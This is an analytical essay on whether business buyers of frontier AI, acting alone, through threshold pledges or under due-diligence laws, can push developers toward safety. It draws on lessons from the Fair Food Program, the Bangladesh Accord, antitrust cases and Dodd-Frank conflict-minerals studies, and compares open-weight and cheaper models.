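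A survey that asked managers whether safety matters would have the same problem, because a manager who said yes might be thinking only of leaked files. Researchers could instead ask several hundred corporate buyers to choose between pairs of offers. The offers would vary separately in price, coding performance, protection of the buyer's data and protection of outsiders, for example through an independent audit of how the developer controls its unreleased models. The extra price at which half the buyers gave up a feature would measure what it was worth to a typical buyer. If a typical buyer would pay 12% more for better coding, 8% more for data protection and 1% more for the audit, the audit would be worth $22,000 on a yearly bill of $2.2 million.

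People may say they care about strangers more than their spending shows, so an experiment with actual purchases would be more convincing. A marketplace could randomly split new business customers into two groups. Both would see independent grades for each model's reliability and data security, and one would also see grades for how well each developer protects outsiders. Since both groups would see the same models and prices, any consistent difference in what they bought would come from the extra grades. If there was no difference, a developer would have little reason to expect that protecting outsiders would increase its sales, at least to new customers.

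## Whether buyers acting together can change developers' conduct

A single customer that demands an audit of a developer's unreleased models has little to bargain with, and if it stops buying, it loses a tool that its rivals still have. A buyer coalition, a group of buyers who commit to the same purchasing rule, can move a noticeable share of a developer's revenue at once. Its members can also split the cost of lawyers and auditors, so a $5 million audit would cost 250 companies $20,000 each. They can make the rule conditional, so no member has to act until enough others have committed.

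But joining a coalition doesn't give a company a reason to care about people outside it. In the earlier example of a two-month delay for extra safety tests, the ten thousand customers acting together would still lose $500 million and gain only $125 million in safety, because nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. Coalitions can therefore help companies that want a safer race but can't afford to act alone, though they won't make indifferent companies careful.

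### A threshold pledge in numbers

Suppose some of Anthropic's customers circulate this pledge:

> This pledge binds us only if customers who supply at least 10% of Anthropic's revenue sign it by 30 June. If they do, each of us will stop buying Anthropic's models on 1 January unless the company accepts a yearly outside audit that covers unreleased models.

Ten per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $3.5 billion. The five largest customers supply about 5% each on average, so two of them could reach 10%. The other customers that pay at least $100,000 supply roughly 49% in total, and it would take about 2,400 of average size to reach 10%. A smaller group might be enough if it included the larger companies. About 250 customers pay at least $10 million each. Without the top five, they supply at least $2.45 billion, or 7% of revenue, and probably much more.

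A company that signs early risks little, because the pledge lapses if too few others follow. A late signer can determine whether the pledge takes effect. If customers with 9% of revenue have signed by 29 June, another with 1% would put the pledge into effect for the full $3.5 billion, ten times what that customer could withhold alone.

A company can still stay out of the pledge and hope that others will win the audit. A software company might also sign, see banks and hospitals meet the threshold, and find that its rivals are still using Claude. It could insist that most of its rivals sign too, but an agreement among direct competitors carries more legal risk.

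Anthropic would compare the cost of agreeing with the cost of losing these customers. It keeps about 65 cents of each dollar they pay after the costs of serving and selling to them, so losing $3.5 billion in sales would cost it about $2.3 billion a year. A $50 million audit would cost far less. Delaying a new model by six months might cost more than all the signatories spend, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent releases. A coalition of this size is therefore more likely to win an audit than a slowdown.

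Growth also weakens the threat. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace, the company would replace a tenth of its third-quarter revenue in about a month, provided it had the computers to serve new customers. The coalition might do more damage by lowering the share price, if investors took a public walkout as a sign that other customers would follow.

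### What a buyer owes before a coalition exists

Frontier AI's customers could probably force changes together that none could force alone. But they have no way of making decisions together, so it's odd to say that they have a duty as a group. The philosopher Stephanie Collins thinks the duty falls on individuals instead. For example, strangers on a beach might be able to save a drowning swimmer only by launching a heavy boat together. No group yet exists to blame if the swimmer drowns, but each person has a duty to take steps towards forming one, such as calling to the others and responding when they call. Once they have organised, the group has a duty to rescue the swimmer, and each member has a duty to do their part.

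Companies can organise more easily than strangers on a beach, because they have trade associations, lawyers and regular meetings. The security chiefs of the largest American banks already have a group, which helped design Anthropic's replacement for its data retention rule. A bank that says it can't influence developers on its own should at least have asked that group to discuss catastrophic risk.

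Elizabeth Cripps, who writes about climate change, argues that a person who finds collective action missing can promote it, do what a fair joint scheme would require of them, or reduce the harm directly. She gives priority to promoting collective action, because living as if the scheme already existed may use up effort and achieve little. For an AI buyer, that means recruiting other companies matters more than cancelling its own contract. Reducing the harm directly might mean donating to safety research.

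Hassoun asks more of individuals in *Ethical Consumption*. She argues that when no law or other coercive scheme solves the problem, affluent people must buy ethically if their actions and other people's could together make a real difference, even if one person's purchases make none. If it's enough that others *could* join, the owner of the software company with 50 programmers would have to give up AI agents while all her rivals kept them, which seems too much to ask when she might lose her business.

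Refusing a conditional pledge is much harder to justify. The owner's excuse was that she would suffer alone and achieve nothing, but a well-designed pledge would release her before that happened. If she still won't sign, she needs a different reason, such as doubt that the audit would help or a belief that the race isn't dangerous.

### Coalitions that changed their suppliers

Buyers have organised to improve working conditions and cut pollution. The two strongest examples come from farming and clothing.

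In the Fair Food Program, buyers such as McDonald's and Walmart sign binding agreements with the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida. They pay a premium of about a penny a pound for tomatoes and buy only from growers who follow a code of conduct. An independent council audits the farms and runs a complaints line for workers. A grower who breaks the most serious rules, such as the ban on forced labour, loses access to every participating buyer. The programme spread to most of Florida's tomato industry in 2011. Before then, prosecutors had brought a series of forced-labour cases in the state's fields. The programme's monitors report that such abuse has almost disappeared from participating farms.

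The Bangladesh Accord began after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with trade unions. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much it bought, towards inspections of about 1,600 factories, and promised to drop any factory that refused to make repairs. By 2018 the factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the hazards that inspectors initially found. Unions accused two brands of doing too little to get repairs done, took them to arbitration and won settlements, one for $2.3 million.

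In 2012 the clothing company PVH signed a predecessor to the Accord, a safety agreement that would take effect only once four companies had joined. The German retailer Tchibo signed later that year, but no other company did before Rana Plaza collapsed. The condition protected PVH and Tchibo from acting alone, but the agreement had no effect for a year while the factories stayed dangerous.

Carbon removal shows how buyers can jointly reward suppliers. In 2022, Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched Frontier, a fund unrelated to frontier AI, and promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier signs contracts to pay for each tonne once a supplier has removed it. This gave start-ups firm orders to show investors, though by 2025 they had delivered only a small part of what they had sold. AI buyers could promise $1 billion of orders to the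 first developer that passes a demanding audit, but this would add $1 billion to the race unless they moved the money from existing contracts.

The First Movers Coalition, which the World Economic Forum and the US government launched in 2021, asks for less. Its members promise, for example, that at least 10% of the steel they buy in 2030 will be made with almost no emissions. The promises aren't enforceable, and a steelmaker can't borrow against them as it could against a signed order. It's too early to judge the results, but members can easily drop their promises if clean steel stays expensive.

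The Fair Food Program and the Accord worked because buyers signed binding terms, inspectors checked the suppliers, and a supplier that failed lost sales quickly. A few large buyers made that threat serious. Outside pressure pushed buyers to join. Taco Bell's parent company agreed to the farmworkers' terms only after a four-year boycott, and clothing brands signed the Accord soon after their labels were found in the rubble of the Rana Plaza factory collapse. No comparable disaster has yet embarrassed the companies that buy frontier AI.

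AI buyers also have less power over developers than Walmart has over a tomato farm, and copying the contracts from Florida won't change that. Tomato growers and garment factories were numerous and mostly much smaller than their buyers, whereas frontier developers are few and larger than most of their customers. When computing is short, developers also have other customers waiting.

### Buyer groups for AI

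The largest AI buyers' group is probably the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American public agencies unrelated to the research group GovAI. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, it began when the city asked suppliers about privacy and data use and they hesitated to answer. Other agencies had the same problem. About 50 of them met in November 2023, and by April 2026 the coalition had members in more than 900 agencies and was becoming an independent non-profit (Andrews 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*).

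Its main tools are a fact sheet that suppliers fill in and standard clauses that agencies can add to their contracts. The clauses require the supplier to keep the fact sheet accurate, explain how its system produces outputs and show that it manages bias. In *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, Polsky and Doty (2024) argue that common standards give agencies leverage because technology companies don't want to build a different product for each city. One agency they describe couldn't get a translation tool's accuracy figure because the supplier called it proprietary.

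The fact sheets have produced much less information than the agencies wanted. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets, each with 23 open questions, and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Twenty-one of the 39 sheets gave no performance results, and 22 got the lowest score for describing their training data. None of the reported results came from a publicly available test. One supplier claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", which an agency cannot check.

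Many suppliers treated the sheet as an advertisement, partly because the coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable register. The coalition mainly checked that sheets were complete and left each agency to judge the answers. Suppliers also worried about lawsuits and about revealing too much to competitors. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation, and one official described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency. But for a condition on catastrophic risk, a form that the seller fills in and nobody verifies would be nearly worthless.

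The GovAI Coalition doesn't try to reduce catastrophic risk. Polsky and Doty observe that national governments lead on that risk, while cities and states deal with everyday uses of AI. Many of the suppliers are small firms that build on other companies' models, and in some fact sheets the supplier passed responsibility on to those companies. A city may therefore have 23 answers from the maker of its chatbot but none from the developer of the underlying model.

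Governments have had more success using their joint buying power to get discounts. California's departments, cities and counties can buy Claude at half price under a statewide agreement (EIN Presswire's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*). The announcement mentions free training for staff but no condition on how Anthropic develops its models. The GSA, which buys for American federal agencies, negotiated the same discount from OpenAI for 27 months from October 2026. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a joint contract may also lock many governments into the same bad terms.

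By the end of 2026, no group of companies appears to have made its spending on frontier AI conditional on developers reducing catastrophic risk. The Dumfries House Principles, announced that December, are a pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies about their own conduct (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The best evidence that business customers can change a frontier developer's conduct is still the dispute over data retention, which they won without any formal pledge.

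### When a joint refusal breaks competition law

A company acting alone can almost always legally refuse to buy from a developer. An agreement between companies to refuse is a group boycott, and American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some boycotts automatically, especially when firms use them to shut out a competitor. In other cases they weigh the effects on competition.

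Good intentions are a weak defence for buyers accused of breaking antitrust law by acting together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price, even though the society argued that cheap engineering endangered the public. Political boycotts get more protection. In 1982 the Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. But in 1990 it denied that protection to lawyers who had refused court-appointed work until the city paid them more. Businesses that jointly demand a safety audit fall between these cases, and their position would be stronger if they asked for nothing that benefits themselves, such as a lower price.

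A lawsuit against advertisers has already tested part of this law. Engadget's *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit* describes the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) as a project of the World Federation of Advertisers through which companies bargained with online platforms over safety standards. In 2024 Elon Musk's X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming they had used GARM to withhold billions of dollars from the platform. Within days, the federation announced that it would close GARM.

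On 26 March 2026, Judge Jane Boyle in Texas dismissed X's lawsuit. She ruled that X had to show the kind of harm that competition law exists to prevent, and that losing sales wasn't enough. X had not alleged that the boycott would let a rival platform "corner the supply market for online advertising space" (Legal Reader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026)). A court in the same district dismissed a similar suit by the video company Rumble but left it free to try again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

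Although the advertisers had won in court, the federation settled with X in July and promised not to revive GARM or start anything like it (Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026)). The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an AI coalition might face a developer with far more money for lawyers than X had reason to spend on GARM. Regulators can also object to coordinated boycotts. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge only if they agreed not to coordinate advertising boycotts over publishers' political views.

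Boyle's reasoning suggests that a coalition should ask every developer for the same audit. Telling members to leave OpenAI for Anthropic would look more like an attempt to help a competitor, particularly if Amazon or Google joined the coalition, since both own stakes in Anthropic. Demanding an audit from each developer separately would also be safer than demanding that all of them slow down together, which subscribers have already challenged in court.

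Other precautions concern how members work together. An independent non-profit could write and publish the standard. A trustee could add up members' spending in confidence, so that competitors never see each other's budgets or prices. The coalition could draw members from many trades and leave each free to buy elsewhere or resign. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat joint sustainability standards leniently if they are open to all, avoid sharing sensitive information, and either don't raise prices much or cover no more than 20% of the market. It's unclear whether an AI safety standard would qualify.

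The safest design would let each company decide whether to stop buying once the trustee announces that the threshold has been met. But members would then lose the pledge's main attraction, the assurance that the others would act. A coalition that wants a binding promise could first ask the Justice Department whether it would object. In 2011 the department told the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour-rights group, that it didn't intend to challenge a plan for universities to require that clothing with their logos come from factories paying a living wage.

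## What conflict-minerals and supply-chain laws show about responsible buying

Buyers that agree among themselves on what to demand from a supplier risk breaking competition law. A law that puts the same duty on every large buyer avoids that risk, and no covered company can gain an advantage by opting out. The United States and the European Union have passed such laws for minerals and other goods. These laws require due diligence, meaning a buyer must keep looking for harm in its supply chain, try to prevent it and report what it finds.

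The best evidence on how these laws work comes from section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which are used in phones, cars and jewellery. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo were making money by taxing and extorting miners of these metals. Congress hoped that companies would stop helping to fund the violence if they had to say publicly where their metals came from.

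### What the laws require

Section 1502 applies to companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. As Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, a company must first make a reasonable inquiry into whether the metals in its products came from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. If they did, it must investigate further. It must also report each year on the smelters that processed the metals and its attempts to find the mine, but it may keep buying them even if the mine funds a militia.

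Three European laws go further in some respects:

| Law | Companies covered | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 1502 (first reports in 2014) | Those that file with the SEC and need any of the four metals in their products | Ask where the metals come from, investigate if necessary, report every year | None for buying conflict minerals; possible liability for bad-faith filings |
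| EU conflict minerals regulation (2021) | EU importers of the same metals and their ores, above set yearly volumes | Check suppliers in conflict zones anywhere in the world, use outside audits, report every year | National authorities can order corrections; each country sets its own penalties |
| German supply chain act (2023) | Those with at least 1,000 staff in Germany | Look for and act on human-rights and some environmental risks at their own sites and direct suppliers; check indirect suppliers when there is evidence of abuse | Fines of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for large companies; exclusion from public contracts |
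| EU due diligence directive (from 2029) | EU companies with more than 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign ones with more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover | Find, prevent and end actual and potential harm to people and the environment, in their own work and their supply chains | National fines, with a cap of 3% of worldwide turnover |

The EU cut back its directive before any company had to comply with it. The original version covered companies with 1,000 staff and €450 million in turnover, according to the law firm Eubelius. A package of amendments called Omnibus I raised those thresholds and took effect on 18 March 2026, DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The package also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims could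 sue a company, Energy Advice Hub reports, so victims will depend on each country's own law.

Other governments have also retreated. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the yearly report and keep fines only for serious breaches. SEC staff said in 2017 that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that skipped the further investigation. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained in a letter to President Trump that the American rule had helped drive US and allied firms out of Central Africa and was ceding influence to China.

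### Reports that trace nothing

Most companies that filed under section 1502 couldn't say where their metals came from. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed all the reports from 2014 and 2015, about 1,300 a year. In 2014, 77% of companies couldn't determine the source, rising to 79% in 2015, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Conflict minerals and firms’ ignorance over their supply chains*. Only 1% could certify with great certainty that their products were free of conflict minerals.

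Kim and Davis don't think the companies were lying. A phone maker buys a circuit board from a firm that buys chips from another firm, which may not know who supplied its tantalum. Companies with more suppliers had more trouble tracing their minerals, and spending more on the search didn't measurably improve the results. Even Intel, which had a strong reputation for avoiding conflict minerals and was praised by a campaign group in 2015 for a conflict-free product line, said in its 2016 filing that it couldn't certify all of its products.

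Some companies also did little more than fill in the form. *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, a law article on the first reports, found that only about 7% of companies described strong due diligence. The rule gave them little reason to do better, because a company that calls its products conflict-free needs an outside audit, while one that admits it doesn't know whether they are avoids it.

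Even with practice, many companies still seem unable to trace their minerals. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, examined a random sample of 100 filings from 2023 and estimated that 62% of the companies that investigated further couldn't determine the source of their minerals.

### What happened in Congo

Many companies found it easier to leave Congo than to trace minerals there. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, point out that Congo supplied a tiny share of the world's gold, tin and tungsten, and about 15% of its coltan, a tantalum ore. In 2011 two industry groups, whose members included Apple, HP and Nokia, stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals didn't fund the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin then stopped buying there. Chinese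 buyers, whom the American law didn't cover, kept buying at a large discount.

This withdrawal hurt people who had nothing to do with the militias. An estimated 785,000 people had worked in eastern Congo's small mines before the law. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (*Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, 2016) studied deaths among their babies, using a survey that asked mothers about children who had died between 2007 and 2013. They looked at villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the area the US government had mapped as a conflict zone. They compared these with villages near similar mines outside the zone, and with villages inside the zone but far from such a mine.

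Infant deaths rose from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births in the villages that the boycott hit. The researchers found signs that mothers there could afford less health care, such as bed nets to prevent disease. Infant deaths also rose near mines that no armed group had controlled, but not near gold mines, which the boycott largely spared.

Parker and colleagues calculate that the law would have had to prevent 116 violent incidents near a baby's village during the baby's first year to make up for the added danger. Only 29 of the 7,697 babies in their data lived near that many. Their estimate covers the whole disruption, including the Congolese government's six-month ban on small-scale mining, so it may exaggerate the effect of the American law. But they think the ban was probably a response to that law.

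The law seems to have made violence worse too, at least at first. Stoop and colleagues followed 70 territories in eastern Congo month by month from 2004 to 2015, and compared the 27 affected by the law and the government's ban with the rest. In an affected territory with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a battle in a given month rose by 44%, of looting by 51% and of violence against civilians by 28%. Over the full period, they found no significant rise in any of these in territories without gold mines. One explanation is that armed groups left the boycotted mines and fought over gold, which is much easier to smuggle.

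Baik and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and counted violent events from 2010 to 2019. After companies began filing reports in 2014, violence in the mining regions of Congo and its neighbours fell by about 35% relative to other regions.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different baseline periods. Stoop and colleagues compare the years after July 2010, when the law passed, with the years before it. Baik and colleagues compare the years after 2014 with 2010–2014, when buyers were already leaving. Suppose a district had 100 clashes a year before the law, 150 during the boycott and 100 once companies were filing reports. The first method would show a 50% rise during the boycott, and the second would show a fall of a third afterwards. Both would be correct, but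 the district would be no safer than before the law.

The extra time doesn't fully explain the difference. GAO used data up to 2022 and still found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It did find that violence had spread, particularly around small gold mines. The SEC disputed some of these findings, and GAO made what it considered minor adjustments.

Baik and colleagues also cover a wider area. Their 35% figure comes from ten countries and large industrial mines, and they acknowledge that those records make it hard to separate mines for the four metals from other mines. When they looked only at small mines in eastern Congo, violence fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten were common and, on weaker evidence, rose where gold was common. This result is much closer to what the other researchers found.

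The law therefore probably cut off some of the armed groups' income from the three metals that are hard to smuggle. This doesn't show that people in eastern Congo were better off, since none of the studies of violence includes the babies who died because their parents had lost an income.

### Why smelters mattered

Section 1502 worked best where buyers could check a small number of smelters instead of thousands of mines. Stoop and colleagues had records of 2,282 small mines in eastern Congo alone, while Baik and colleagues followed only 301 smelters worldwide. Once a smelter has melted ore, nobody can tell where it came from, so inspectors have to check the smelter's purchases beforehand. An industry programme audits smelters and publishes a list of those that pass, so a phone maker can choose metal from an approved smelter without sending anyone to a mine.

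Once a smelter passed its audit, more companies bought from it, directly or through their suppliers. Companies whose reports had been downloaded by many people were also more likely to turn to approved smelters. This is the best evidence that disclosure can change what companies buy even without a serious legal penalty. But the effect depended on public interest and on a list that told buyers which smelters were acceptable.

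The American conflict-minerals law gave companies no reason to stay and improve the mines. A company that had to explain where its tin came from could buy it from another country instead. The clothing brands that signed the Bangladesh Accord had promised to help pay for safer factories, so they had a reason to stay until the repairs were done.

### A company choosing an AI vendor

An AI buyer can trace its supply chain far more easily than a phone maker can. A bank that contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI already knows who trained the models. If it also uses AI through a software firm, it may need to ask which model the product runs on and require notice of any change. A frontier developer is a choke point in the supply chain, as a smelter is, but it also causes the danger the buyer is worried about, so the buyer doesn't have to trace its money past the developer.

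A law modelled on section 1502 could require large companies to publish how much they paid each frontier developer, what safety evidence they asked for and what they received. Most could report this within days, but readers wouldn't know how to judge it. Readers of conflict-minerals reports could check whether a smelter was on the approved list, but nobody publishes an agreed list of acceptable frontier developers. A company could truthfully report that it had paid OpenAI $6 million and received its safety framework, and then keep buying as before.

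An approved list would also be harder to design for AI, both because experts disagree about how to test models and because there are so few frontier developers. If half of the 301 smelters failed a standard, buyers would still have plenty of choice. But the handful of frontier developers might all fail a strict standard, or all pass a lenient one that would then reward none of them. Buyers would learn more from an audit of each developer against its own safety framework.

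The harm differs as well, because the catastrophe that critics of the race fear hasn't happened. Due diligence can apply to harm that hasn't happened yet. A clothing company, for example, is supposed to act on cracks in a factory wall before the building collapses. But engineers can check the wall against a building code, and researchers could later count how many factories had been repaired. Researchers also counted battles and infant deaths in Congo, and so learned that a well-meant law had done damage. A law for AI buyers could fail in the same way for years without anyone being able to show it, because researchers can't count catastrophes that didn't happen.

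AI buyers are less likely than mineral buyers were to leave all at once, because a phone maker can get tin from another country but an AI buyer can't get a frontier model from a company outside the race. Leaving would also mostly hurt the buyer, whereas the companies that left Congo hurt miners most. The greater risk for AI is therefore that thousands of companies will file accurate reports that change nothing.

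But if a law made only American companies stop buying, customers elsewhere could take their place, as Chinese buyers did in Congo. A law that covers buyers in only one country would work better if it made them ask their suppliers for improvements instead.

### Whether existing laws already cover AI vendors

Section 1502 and the EU minerals regulation apply to AI only through the metals in computer chips. The two broader laws might cover some of a developer's conduct, but they are much better suited to addressing harm to workers than the race. If a developer's contractor forced people to label violent images for training data, a German company that bought the model might have to act once it had evidence of the abuse.

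The German act is poorly suited to catastrophic risk because it mostly lists particular abuses, such as child labour and unsafe workplaces. It also covers other serious violations, but only if they are obviously unlawful. Training a more capable model is generally legal, so a buyer could reasonably conclude that the act doesn't require it to do anything about the race.

The EU directive leaves more room for argument because it covers potential as well as actual harm, and the rights it protects include the right to life. Companies may deal first with the most severe and most likely risks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, still calls the weakened directive a landmark because very large companies must look for harm across their worldwide chain of activities.

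A buyer's lawyers could point out that the directive concerns suppliers that contribute to a company's own products and services, so it might cover an AI agent that handles loan applications but not one that tidies internal files. They could also say that a developer hasn't violated anyone's rights by building a powerful model, or that the chance of catastrophe is too uncertain to require action. Courts are unlikely to settle these questions before companies have to comply in 2029.

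The directive may matter more for developers than for their customers, because it also covers a company's own operations. Anthropic would pass the €1.5 billion threshold if its revenue continued at its third-quarter pace and about 3% of it came from the EU. It would then have to look for potential harm from its own work, which is a more direct way to make training safer than asking its customers to look for that harm.

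For now, the most relevant guidance for buyers is voluntary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* says it is meant for companies that invest in, develop or use AI, which includes a bank that only buys models. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* describes a six-step process. In the OECD's general approach to due diligence, a company adopts a policy, looks for harm, acts to prevent or reduce it, checks the results, reports on them and helps repair any damage.

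OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance doesn't identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. A buyer worried about the race would have to add its own questions, as with the EU's standard clauses for buying AI.

Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance is meant to help companies follow the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. Those guidelines separate a company that contributes to harm from one that is only linked to it through a supplier. A company contributes if it substantially helps or encourages someone else to cause the harm, and trivial contributions don't count. A customer that pays Anthropic $2 billion a year might meet that test, but the software company with 50 programmers almost certainly wouldn't. A company that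 is only linked to the harm should still use whatever influence it has over its supplier.

People who think a company has ignored the guidelines can complain to a government office in any country that has signed up to them. These offices can mediate and publish their conclusions, but they can't impose fines. Even before the directive applies, a campaign group could use such a complaint to ask a large bank what it had done about catastrophic risk from the models it buys. The bank would struggle to answer if it had never asked the models' developers about that risk.

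## Whether open-weight, older or smaller models avoid funding the race

A bank that asks the developers of its AI models about catastrophic risk and dislikes their answers can look for a way to pay them less, or nothing. It could use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. It could also choose an older or cheaper model from the same developer, or a small specialised one from a company outside the race.

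### Who earns money from an open-weight model

Many open-weight models come from companies in the race. Google makes Gemma, Meta makes Llama, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025. The Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open-weight models and are trying to catch up with the leading developers. A bank that pays to use DeepSeek's model through DeepSeek's own service funds the developer directly, even though it could have downloaded the same model for free.

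A bank that runs Gemma on its own machines pays Google nothing for the model. Its money goes to staff, electricity and a chipmaker, usually Nvidia. The bank is still indirectly connected to the race, because Nvidia supplies frontier developers and bought shares in Anthropic in November. But while chips are scarce, the bank's purchases leave fewer for developers to use for training.

A bank without its own machines can pay an independent host to run open models for it, at a price per token. These hosts are no longer tiny. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts one of them, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's pay-per-use service handled at the end of March.

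Some hosts share their income with the model's developer. Meta receives a percentage of revenue from companies that host Llama, according to a March 2025 court filing reported in The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. The filing doesn't name the companies, but Meta's public list of hosting partners includes smaller firms such as Groq as well as the big cloud providers. A buyer should ask its host whether it pays the developer and whose computers it rents.

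Of the ways to run an open model, renting from a large cloud company keeps the least money out of the race, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build or fund frontier AI. A firm that switches from Claude to an open model on Google's cloud still pays a frontier developer, though probably much less. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* includes a passage from MIT Sloan saying that open models cost 87% less to run than closed ones. At that rate, a firm that had spent $1 million a year on Claude would pay Google $130,000.

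A firm that switches to cheaper models might spend the savings on more AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks at businesses that use model-serving platforms, which offer both open and closed models. In June 2026 the median business in this group spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median business that pays for AI. This suggests that a firm can adopt open models and remain a large customer of frontier developers. It doesn't show that open models raised these firms' spending, because they were probably heavy users already.

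### Older and cheaper models from the same developer

Customers who buy a developer's older model still fund that developer. In Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models, which Willison (2026) reproduces, customers spent more than twice as much on Sonnet 4.6, released in February, as on its successor, Sonnet 5. Customers who stay on an older model give Anthropic slightly less reason to hurry its next release, but Anthropic decides how long the older model stays on sale.

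How much a cheaper model contributes to funding the race depends on its margin, the part of the price left after the cost of running it. Anthropic's margins for individual models don't appear to be public. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives only company-wide margins, which Anthropic expected to rise from minus 94% in 2024 to 77% by 2028.

Prices are enough to answer most of the question without those margins. Suppose a firm has Fable 5.1 read 100 billion tokens and write 10 billion in a year. It would pay $1.5 million, compared with $300,000 for the same number of tokens from Sonnet 5.5. Even if Sonnet cost nothing to run, Anthropic would have only $300,000 to spend on other things. Fable would leave Anthropic less than that only if running it took more than 80% of the $1.5 million, and the average share across all Anthropic's models was about 15% in the first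 half of 2026.

Switching to the cheaper model therefore almost certainly cuts the firm's contribution, unless the firm uses about five times as many tokens. That could happen if the cheaper model needs many more attempts to finish a task, or if managers stop monitoring spending.

### Smaller models from outside the race

Some companies sell models for narrow jobs without competing to build the most capable AI. The German company DeepL trains its own translation models. IBM's Granite models, some of them small enough to run on a laptop, can summarise documents and answer questions about a company's files. Neither could replace a coding agent from Anthropic or OpenAI, but many firms have more need for translation software.

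General-purpose models from companies clearly outside the race are harder to find. Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight* lists Mistral, Nvidia, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab as makers of open models. A buyer who helps one of them grow might be funding another frontier developer.

A company can also build a specialised model from an open one. The telecoms company AT&T does this for call transcription and customer service, according to The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. It avoids Chinese models and works with Gemma and Llama, so it still starts from models made by companies in the race. AT&T says that open models trained on its own data match or beat closed ones at their particular tasks (Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026)).

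### What the buyer gives up

In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of the year. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released within days of it in April, scored 159.4.

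The lag is longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

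Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are catching up faster each time. In their tests, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, an early model built for agent work. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but the researchers still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. A company that chooses a model by test scores alone could therefore overlook differences that matter in daily use.

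Switching from a frontier model to a cheaper closed model may sacrifice less capability than switching to an open one. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was about 3 points behind Opus 4.6, which came out the same month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini was about 7 points behind the full GPT-5.4. A buyer that needs close to frontier capability might therefore contribute less to the race by choosing a developer's cheaper model, though the money would still go to that developer.

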